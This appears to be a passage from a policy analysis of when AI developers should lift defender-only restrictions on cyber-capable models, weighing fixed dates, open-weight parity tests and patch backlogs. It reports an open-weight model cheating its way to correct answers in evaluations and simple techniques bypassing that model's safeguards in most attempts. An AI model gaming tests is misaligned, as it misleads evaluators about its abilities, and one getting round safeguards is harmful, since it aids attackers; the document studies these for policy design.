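Two studies give values for N. The security company Qualys, in *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* (2009), found that organisations took about 30 days to halve the number of critical flaws on their machines. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Both predate the AI-driven surge in patches, so a developer setting a limit now should look for newer figures.

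The last row of this table is an invented mixture, in which 90% of machines follow the 30-day pattern and the other 10% take three years to halve:

| How fast the unpatched share halves | Exposed after 90 days | After 180 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Every 55 days | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| Mixture of fast and slow machines | 21% | 10% | 8% |

Verizon found that about 8% of the flaws it tracked were still open after a year, whereas steady halving every 55 days would have left 1%. This can happen because, once the well-run machines are patched, nearly all the rest are ones their owners rarely or never update.

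For example, Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview had found a way to forge the certificates that the encryption library wolfSSL uses to check a website's identity. The library's maintainers fixed the flaw, but billions of devices contain wolfSSL. For each type of device, the manufacturer has to add the new version to its own software, test it and send it out. Some manufacturers have gone out of business, and some devices can't receive updates. A factory or hospital may have to stop a machine to update it, and may not know that the machine contains wolfSSL.

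In the mixed case, extending the limit from 180 days to 365 reduces exposure only from 10% to 8%. No reasonable time limit will eliminate the remaining exposure. Owners of equipment that is still exposed need other protection, such as disconnecting it from the internet, and if the date is published, they at least know when they need it by.

To choose a length, a developer can work backwards from the share of machines it is willing to leave exposed. If a patch takes d days to appear and the acceptable share is s, the time needed is

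d + N × log₂(1/s).

For the share of machines left unpatched to fall to 5%, it has to halve about 4.3 times. If the patch comes out after 90 days, the period lasts 220 days when each halving takes 30 days and 328 days when each takes 55. Releasing the patch after 30 days instead of 90 saves 60 days in either case. Cutting the halving time from 55 days to 30 saves 108 days, so a developer that wants a shorter period might do more good by helping people install patches than by hurrying the people who write them.

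The formula applies to a flaw found on the first day. In a 180-day period, with N at 55 and patches arriving 30 days after discovery, that flaw would leave about 15% of machines exposed at the end, while one found on day 120 would leave 69%. Because defenders keep finding flaws throughout the period, a time limit can allow for the first large batch but never for all of them.

If Silvanovich is right that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit almost immediately with the tools they already have, that is also a reason to choose a shorter limit than the formula gives. Unpatched machines would be in danger with or without a general release, so restricting the model while people install patches would prevent fewer attacks than the exposed share suggests.

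### Ways to cheat

A developer can date the start of the period too late by leaving out partners who got access early. Cryptographic hashes don't solve this problem, because they can't rule out that a developer had something earlier. The commitment dates in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it published the hash. An outsider would need the partners' access records to detect a late start date.

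Extending a defender-only period unnoticed is harder if the end date is public from the start. Willis (2025) describes a trial in which Project Zero, within about a week of reporting a flaw, publishes the name of the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. An AI developer could do the same for each capability it restricts, and publish any extension and the reason for it before the original date passes.

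Anthropic's handling of its own disclosure deadlines shows why this is needed. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that about three weeks after the ledger's launch, ten findings were past the 90-day limit and still unpublished. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still had overdue high- and critical-severity flaws, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Anthropic may have had good reasons to wait in each case. But its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14-day extensions and adjustments in extenuating circumstances, and exceptions that broad make a deadline closer to a target.

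On the final day, a developer could release a model with the right name that refuses most of the useful requests. OpenAI's defender and public versions of GPT-5.6 show how much two versions can differ. The rule should therefore require the same test for both versions and set in advance how close their results must be. It should also cover price and usage limits, because a function that few people can afford is hardly available to the public.

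Replacing the model is the most likely problem, because a company can do it without intending to cheat. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public, and it introduced the successor, Mythos 5, 63 days after announcing the Preview. If each new model started its own 90-day defender-only period, the Preview's period would have become irrelevant before it ended, and a company that releases models every few months could keep restarting the period for years.

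The countdown to public release should be tied to a capability, such as the ability to complete a named set of exploit-building tasks that Mythos Preview could complete in April. A stronger successor could have its own countdown for whatever it adds, while the original one kept running. The public would then get each level of capability a fixed time after defenders did, even if defenders always had something better.

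### For and against a date

The strongest argument for a fixed date is that nobody can dispute whether, say, 180 days have passed. Without a date, a company can always cite one more unpatched flaw or weakness in a safeguard as a reason to wait. A date also gives everyone else a reason to prepare. A hospital that knows when attackers may get a better tool can schedule repairs, and a software maker can put more people on security before then.

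However, a fixed date ends the period whether or not maintainers have patched the flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, or about 12%. Some of those reports were recent and others may have been false alarms, so the figure doesn't mean that maintainers failed on the rest. A deadline could plausibly have led a large company that had been slow to act to patch more, but it is much less likely to have had that effect on a volunteer who was already overwhelmed. In May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

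Software makers raised similar objections when Project Zero consulted them about its new limits. Silvanovich reports that they worried a sudden cut would expose users while makers were still improving their processes, that makers would fix the flaws with deadlines before more serious ones, and that some would stop trying if they couldn't meet the limit. So Project Zero lowered the limit in steps over more than a year. An AI developer could also release the functions that find flaws before those that build exploits, much as OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

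Smaller steps would also make the date more believable. Publishing one unfixed flaw does limited damage, and Project Zero has done it often enough to convince software makers that it will keep to its deadlines. A developer that planned to release a hacking capability all at once would face heavy pressure to postpone if most known flaws were still unfixed. Software makers who expected a postponement would have little reason to hurry.

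## Ending when open-weight models catch up

The parity trigger ends the defender-only period when somebody else publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The developer can't control when that happens, whereas it could postpone a date it set for itself. The main difficulty is deciding which models count as equally capable.

### Why a match might end the wait

Restricting a model slows down only the attackers who can't get the same capability elsewhere. Once an equally capable open-weight model is out, anyone can download it, remove its refusals and run it without monitoring. From then on, the restriction delays few attackers but still turns away legitimate defenders who lack approval. It does more harm than good, so the developer should lift it. In terms of the earlier test, g rises almost to h while c stays the same.

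Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an open model criminals can run themselves matters more than a stronger one behind a company's controls. If so, a developer could lift its restriction slightly before open-weight models match its own.

The argument is weakest where it claims that c stays the same, because defenders can download the open model too, as Hugging Face's team did in July. If enough rejected defenders switch to it, c also falls, and the test can favour waiting even after parity. Parity therefore makes the decision less important, since the restriction achieves less but also hinders defenders less.

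A hosted model might also remain easier to use than a downloaded one, in which case releasing it would still help some attackers. They are unlikely to choose it for a lower price. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

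Convenience matters more. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, so a private copy needs a server with several data-centre chips. An attacker can rent access to someone else's copy, but loses some privacy. According to Commey's analysis, low-skilled attackers account for most of the harm that a release would add, and they are the most likely to give up at this stage.

Finally, parity means the head start is over, whether or not defenders used it. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. Two months later, Anthropic still knew of no patch for most of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000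 each. Keeping Mythos restricted couldn't have prevented this, so ending the defender-only period at parity can be reasonable even if the period has achieved very little.

### A definition that someone could test

A usable definition might read as follows:

An open-weight model has reached parity with Claude Mythos Preview when an independent tester shows with 95% confidence that the open-weight model's success rate on a named set of tasks is no more than 10 percentage points lower. The comparison is with Mythos Preview as partners could use it in April 2026. The tester gives both models the same tools and spending limit. A second tester must confirm the result on unpublished tasks within 30 days.

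The definition specifies one version of one restricted model, because "the best restricted model" changes every few months. The tester should run that version and keep the results, since the developer may later withdraw it.

Some of the tasks have to stay secret, because an open model's developer can train on a public benchmark until the score is a poor measure of the model's ability on other tasks. Old tasks also become uninformative as models improve. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that comparing models from different periods on a single set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was built.

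Evaluators usually set computing budgets in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its shorter tasks in July and 100 million on a long network attack. But attackers spend money, and at the prices above the same $85 buys almost twice as many tokens from GLM-5.2 as from Opus 4.6. A spending limit is closer to what the trigger is supposed to measure, and open-weight models will often reach parity sooner under one.

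The tester also has to get the best performance it can from both models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, did much of this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to rule out a faulty installation. It tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off. However, it left each model's trained refusals in place. An attacker with the weights would remove those refusals, so a parity test should remove them too.

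#### How close, and how many runs?

If the rule asks only for "no significant difference", a careless test makes parity easier to reach, because a handful of runs can't reveal a difference of any size. The open model should have to show that it is close. Let d be the open model's success rate minus the restricted model's, SE the standard error of that difference, and m the permitted margin. The open model passes if

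d − 1.96 × SE > −m.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provides a real case involving an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on a small corporate network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10.

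Here d is 0.10 and SE is about 0.19, so the left side of the formula is −0.28. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Mythos 5 but would still fail a test with a 10-point margin, because ten runs are too few to rule out that it is much worse. If two models each succeed about half the time, a tester needs around 190 runs of each to bring the margin of error down to 10 points. At $85 a run, that costs about $16,000 per model, which is small compared with the stakes of the decision.

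#### Why the result needs confirming

Once people have copied an open-weight model's weights, its capabilities can't be withdrawn, but testers may later discover that it never matched the restricted model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security lab Irregular in which the model reached right answers by breaking the rules. A model that looks up an answer scores as well as one that works it out, but it can't attack a target for which there is no answer to look up.

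Irregular published its findings about two months after the weights were released, so a 30-day pause alone wouldn't have caught the problem. The second tester should repeat the successful runs and also read their records. Some cheating is a useful skill for an attacker, so the tester should discount only shortcuts that depend on the test's design.

### Parity at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them

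GLM-5.2 shows how much the end date depends on which tasks the rule counts. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that within two weeks, security researchers were describing it as on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. If the rule had counted only those scenarios, the defender-only period could have ended in June.

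GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits, however. CAISI tested this with ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on the part of Chrome that runs web-page code. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%, so a rule based on exploits would have kept the restriction in place.

Two months later, GLM-5.3 came much closer. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for the model as 54.4%, 2.8 points below CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview. If both scores have a standard error of 1.1 points, as CAISI's did, the left side of the formula is about −5.9 points, so GLM-5.3 would pass with a margin of 10 points but fail with a margin of 5. This calculation is only an illustration, because different organisations ran the two tests, and even CAISI's own scores for GLM-5.2 vary between publications (21.4%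 and 24%).

The dates for the different tasks are far apart:

| What the rule measures | Restricted model used as reference | First open-weight model that could plausibly count | Weeks after the April announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 | 10 |
| Building exploits | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | About 20 |
| Attacking a simulated company network | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 30 |

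Skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at another. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. K3 failed to run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Yet in one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had a deliberate route for attackers and no active defenders, so K3 could complete the attack without an exploit as difficult as those ExploitBench requires.

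A benchmark's description can mislead readers about what it measures. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cautions that CyberGym measures something other than finding vulnerabilities, so GLM-5.3's score of 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, may not show that the two models are equally good at finding them. In the CyberGym paper, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only 9 zero-days among them.

It makes sense to define parity with open-weight models separately for each function. A developer could lift restrictions on bug-finding once an open-weight model matches its own model at that task, and keep exploit-building restricted until an open-weight model matches its exploit-building too. This works only if the developer can separate the two skills, which overlap heavily.

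### Where open-weight models stood at the end of 2026

Estimates of how far open models trail the closed frontier differ by several months:

| Evaluator | Open model | What it measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall capability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 months |
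| Epoch AI, autumn | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber ranges | About 4½ months |

The first figure comes from dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated the second from an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on the cyber version of that index. A rule based on the general index could therefore end the defender-only period while open models were still well behind at hacking.

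AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July figure was a real narrowing. It described its cyber ranges as weaker evidence than its 70 shorter tasks because it had fewer ranges. In December it concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. The lag for K3.1 Pro depends slightly on which date is used. Moonshot offered the model on its own service in late October, but its launch post on Kimi promised the weights only by 4 November. Measured to 4 November, K3.1 Pro was nearly five months behind Mythos 5. The later date is the right one for a parity trigger because Moonshot could still monitor and block users until the weights were released.

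Sources disagree about how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing had given defenders a head start over attackers with similar models, "but those models have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) summarises the result more cautiously in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated attempts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in calling a competitor dangerous, but its finding is more believable because it also weakens the case for Anthropic's own restriction.

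GLM-5.3 looks less impressive on Barry's index. If it was 6 to 7 months behind when it launched in August, it matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading closed ones. GLM-5.3 is probably close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but weaker at carrying out the long sequences of steps in an attack.

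K3.1 Pro may have the opposite profile. On a harder version of AISI's small corporate network, where the attacker starts outside with no password, it succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21 of 23. AISI didn't have to bypass any safeguards, because the model refused nothing. But AISI didn't test exploit development, and according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had deliberately weakened that skill before publishing the weights. So there is good evidence that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 at attacking networks, but no evidence that it does at writing exploits.

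In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. These results suggest that the first such models arrived sooner than that. By Anthropic's own account, one had arrived by the end of September. But two Chinese companies with partly comparable models are not yet "many", and six months of the forecast period remain.

The closed frontier has also advanced. AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, has no planted route for attackers, and its designers knew of no way in. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed all 12 of their attempts, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every completed run. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027.

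### Why a closed rival doesn't count

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI said both models had beaten its earlier projections. In CAISI's July results, GPT-5.5 was ahead of Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles, by 70.5% to 65.6%, but well behind on ExploitBench, by 40.7% to 57.2%. By late June, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

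GPT-5.5 ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, with classifiers and a vetting programme for the riskier functions. Most attackers couldn't use its full cyber capability, so its existence raised g only a little. If a matching closed model like this were enough to end a defender-only period, the Glasswing restriction might have ended almost as soon as it began. Two developers that each restrict their models could also cite each other's models as a reason to release, even though neither had yet given attackers anything.

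The distinction between closed and open-weight models depends on the closed models' safeguards holding. If a company offers a closed model to everyone and a simple trick gets past its safeguards, attackers have most of what an open-weight model would give them until the company fixes the problem. A second company's success in building a comparable closed model is better used as a warning that an open version may be only months away.

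### Three precedents

#### Foreign availability in export law

Under the US Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR part 768), a company can ask the Commerce Department to lift a national-security export control because buyers can already get the item from foreign suppliers. The department must then establish that a non-US source offers an item of comparable quality, that the country in question can obtain it, and that the quantity available is enough to make the US control ineffective.

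Comparable quality covers function, technical approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. Under that last criterion, a benchmark score that had little to do with real attacks would not count as evidence that an AI model was comparable. The quantity is sufficient if a country can meet its military needs without American supplies. Open weights meet this condition almost automatically because anyone can copy them, although the chips to run them remain limited.

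The President can keep an export control in place despite foreign availability if lifting it would harm national security. The government must then negotiate with the other supplier countries to end that availability. It has six months, or up to eighteen if the President certifies that the talks are making progress, after which it must lift the control. A parity rule for AI could similarly set a deadline for a developer that invokes an exception.

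The Commerce Department has rarely lifted an export control because buyers could get the product elsewhere. In 1989 it lifted controls on desktop computers in the class of IBM's PC AT, over the Pentagon's objections, because Soviet-bloc countries could buy similar machines from other sources. In 2015, after an industry association asked for a review, it found that China had its own supply of comparable plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into computer chips. The government has since restored controls on some advanced etching equipment. It could do so because it can still block sales of new machines, whereas the release of a hacking capability is harder to reverse.

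#### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a related clause in its April 2025 version. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

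GLM-5.3 is close to the case this clause describes. But the clause only permits OpenAI to act, so it can't end a restriction OpenAI prefers to keep. Under the last condition, OpenAI could loosen its vetting a good deal, since Z.ai's safeguards are so easy to bypass, but it couldn't remove every safeguard merely because a competitor had.

#### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and similar abuse. It published larger versions in stages. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the largest version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. OpenAI released the original in November.

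The order of events fits a parity trigger, but replication may have made OpenAI's decision easier without causing it. OpenAI hadn't promised to release the model once someone copied it, and it had been planning larger releases all along. In November it explained that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The case is also a poor guide to the risk of releasing too early, because bad text harms people only as each of them reads it, while a single exploit for a popular browser can endanger millions of machines.

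### How to cheat, and how the trigger could stall

The comparison is the easiest part of the rule to manipulate. A developer that wants an early release can choose tasks that both models nearly always complete, or tasks that neither can. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 tied on Zero Energy, for example, because both failed. The rule should use only tasks on which the restricted model succeeds fairly often but not always. A developer that prefers to keep its restriction can compare its model with a weak or outdated open-weight one. To prevent that, the rule should let anyone nominate an open-weight model for testing.

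Under-testing the open model, even unintentionally, also delays measured parity. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly with its July setup because it didn't try to tune them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the network attack and then stopped, and AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Better software around the model might fix the second problem. One remedy is to let outside teams submit their own setups for the open model and count the best result.

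If other open developers weaken their models as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, published models may never match the restricted one at exploits, even though someone with the weights could train the skill back in. A fair test would therefore give the tester a fixed budget for such retraining. Otherwise, the developers' caution would prolong the restriction on everyone else while attackers quietly restored the missing skill.

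Under an automatic rule, a single competitor could also force every other developer to release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls and gave selected security partners access. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access, arguing that small security teams should have such tools too. In response, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned within days about open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), but by then neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could do much about the launch.

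If both developers had adopted a rule of releasing automatically at parity, Z.ai would in effect have set their release date, with two weeks' notice. Publishing GLM-5.3 had already done much of the damage, so releasing their own models might have added little further harm, but a developer should check that first. A fixed notice period of a month or two between confirmed parity and release would leave time for the check and for building a public version. The period would need a firm end, or it would become another postponement.

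If this condition goes unmet, the most likely reason is that the model used for comparison keeps changing. The first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges arrived in early November, at about the same time as Mythos 5's replacement. If open models stay about five months behind and the rule always compares them with the newest restricted model, they will never reach parity, however good they become. A rule based on exploits that always used Mythos Preview for comparison might already have ended the restriction on the capabilities that model had in April.

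## Ending when the backlog of critical flaws is fixed

Under the backlog trigger, the developer releases the capability once maintainers have fixed the serious flaws that defenders found with the restricted model. This fits the purpose of the wait better than a trigger based on a date or another company's model. But defenders keep finding more flaws, and in 2026 they have added them to the list much faster than maintainers have fixed them.

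### From a suspicion to a repaired machine

A flaw that a model finds starts as a candidate, which may be only a crash or a guess. A reviewer confirms that it is real by reproducing it. Someone reports it to the software's maintainer, who releases a patch, and the owners of affected machines install the patch.

On 22 May, six weeks after the Glasswing launch, Anthropic published counts for most of these stages. They cover more than 1,000 open-source projects that it had scanned with Mythos Preview:

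| Stage | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Candidates, by the model's own rating | 6,202 |
| Candidates that reviewers had assessed | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 75 |
| Installed | No figure |

The model had produced 23,019 candidates in total, most of which it rated less serious. Six outside security firms did nearly all the assessments. Not every row is a subset of the one before it, because the 530 include flaws that Anthropic had sent to maintainers unchecked, at their request. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

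These counts give three possible sizes for the backlog. Maintainers had reports of 455 serious flaws that they hadn't yet patched (530 minus 75). Adding the 827 unreported ones gives 1,282. Anthropic estimated that the 6,202 candidates would eventually yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws, because 62.4% of those assessed were confirmed, which would put the backlog near 3,800. A rule should probably use the middle figure, because most of those flaws have passed a check, unlike the extrapolated ones, and a developer can't reduce it by delaying reports.

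Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched so few flaws. Most of the reports were still well inside the 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded, even at what Anthropic considered a slow pace of reporting. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but such averages usually leave out flaws that are still unpatched, which makes the process look faster than it is.

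In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He also called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since a full description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But the objection matters more once the end of a restriction depends on the numbers, because a company would then be assessing its own work.

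Anthropic's first explanation, that the reports were recent, can no longer account for most of the gap between reports and patches. Anthropic's May dashboard, preserved in a mailing-list post, listed 1,596 reports of all severities and 97 patches. The disclosure window for all of those reports had closed by late August. On 2 November Anthropic knew of 629 patches in total. Even if all 629 were for the May reports, more than 960 of those reports still had no known patch after five months. Some of the reports did not describe real flaws, as Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 unchecked, but overload still looks like a better explanation than recency.

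Even the number of patches is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts it at 217, while Anthropic puts it at 629. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the difference to how each counts. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. The two counts also show different trends. Between early September and 2 November, the ledger gained only 15 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard figure rose by 208, from the 421 recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). If the rule for ending the period said only "fixed", people could disagree about whether repairs had almost stopped or were arriving at 25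 a week.

### Far more flaws, mostly out of sight

The open-source figures cover a small part of the work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports the totals Anthropic published on 6 October. Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic called this a likely undercount because only some partners had answered its survey, and it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

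A trigger can't depend on a total that its publisher thinks may be only a fifth of the true number. The partners' figure also accounts for about 96% of the verified flaws. As Cornelißen points out, flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch never appear in Anthropic's ledger. The partners may well be fixing flaws much faster than volunteers do, but outsiders can't confirm it.

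Two days after publishing those totals, Anthropic wrote that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. This is consistent with the totals, which count the flaws found but not those fixed.

### A queue that grows faster than it shrinks

A backlog behaves like a queue. Each week it changes by

new flaws − fixes − reports that turn out to be wrong.

It shrinks only while the last two together exceed the first. Anthropic's two sets of figures, 164 days apart, make it possible to estimate the speeds:

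| All severities | 22 May | 2 November | Change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at the same speed would have needed nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458. To clear the queue within one year while reports kept arriving, they would have needed to release about 235 patches a week, roughly ten times as many as they did.

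The calculation makes maintainers look further behind than they are, because it counts mistaken reports, which need no patch. But even if only 60% of the reports needed one, about 89 new flaws would arrive each week, almost four times the rate of repair. The queue would therefore keep growing under any plausible share of false alarms.

The number of new reports, however, is partly Anthropic's own choice. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000, so slow human review was limiting how many reached maintainers. Under the service described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), projects that sign up receive reports straight from the model, with no human check. They get warnings sooner but have to do the remaining checking themselves. Anthropic recommends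 the service only to projects that already keep up with serious reports.

The other way to shrink the queue is to fix flaws faster, and there is room to do so. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security in May, its customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 700 a week. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of that work, and it now sends a proposed patch with a report where it can. The Hacker News, citing the security companies 1Password and Veracode, cautions that patches written by AI can contain new flaws. Faster repair could therefore add some flaws to the queue unless somebody checks the patches.

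### When a stronger model looks again

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. It had found fewer than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 using Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6.

An empty backlog can simply mean that the model has found all the flaws it is able to find. If a backlog trigger had applied to Opus 4.6, Mozilla would have met it by fixing at most 27 flaws, about 9% of the 298 that Opus 4.6 and a later, better model found between them. Some of the increase may have come from Mozilla searching more thoroughly the second time, rather than from the better model.

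The list should therefore come from the model whose capability the developer is considering releasing. An empty list from Opus 4.6 is very weak evidence of what strangers could do with Mythos Preview. By the same reasoning, flaws that only a later model can find should be fixed during that model's own defender-only period.

The results were quite different for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos that Anthropic's process had labelled confirmed. After hours of checking, his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. VulnCheck reports that, of a later batch of 34 findings from OSS Scanner, the curl team rejected 19, accepted six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

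None of the 25 findings the team had assessed in that batch was serious. One would expect this if curl, a small and heavily tested program, had nearly run out of severe flaws of the kind these models can find. But minor flaws keep appearing, and reports take time to check even when they are wrong. According to Cornelißen, since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only as public issues, because of the "avalanche" of reports. Under a trigger limited to severe flaws, curl might count as finished, but under one that included every flaw, it would stay on the list for a long time.

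### Does the supply run out?

Security researchers were debating the value of finding flaws long before they used AI to do it. Eric Rescorla asked in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) whether the search made software safer. A flaw that nobody knows about does no harm. Once a researcher finds it and the maker publishes a patch, attackers learn of it too and can attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. The search is therefore worthwhile only if attackers would probably have found the same flaw themselves. When a program contains an enormous number of flaws, two searchers are unlikely to find the same one, and fixing a few leaves attackers with plenty of others.

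Rescorla reasoned that if a program's flaws were running out, people should find fewer of them in a given version as it aged. His data didn't show a clear decline, and he couldn't rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. If the rate does stay constant, defenders can't clear the backlog, and waiting for them to do so is pointless because their repairs would barely reduce the number of flaws attackers could find after release.

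Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years and fifteen versions. They separated the flaws already present at the start from those added later. Reports of the older flaws became less frequent, and the statistical evidence for the decline was strong. But the decline was slow, and the older flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Newer code contained 38% of all the flaws reported during the study.

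Code that no longer changes does seem to have fewer flaws left as people find and fix them, so clearing the backlog has some value. But programmers keep writing new code with new mistakes, so a rule that requires zero flaws in a product still under development will never end the restriction.

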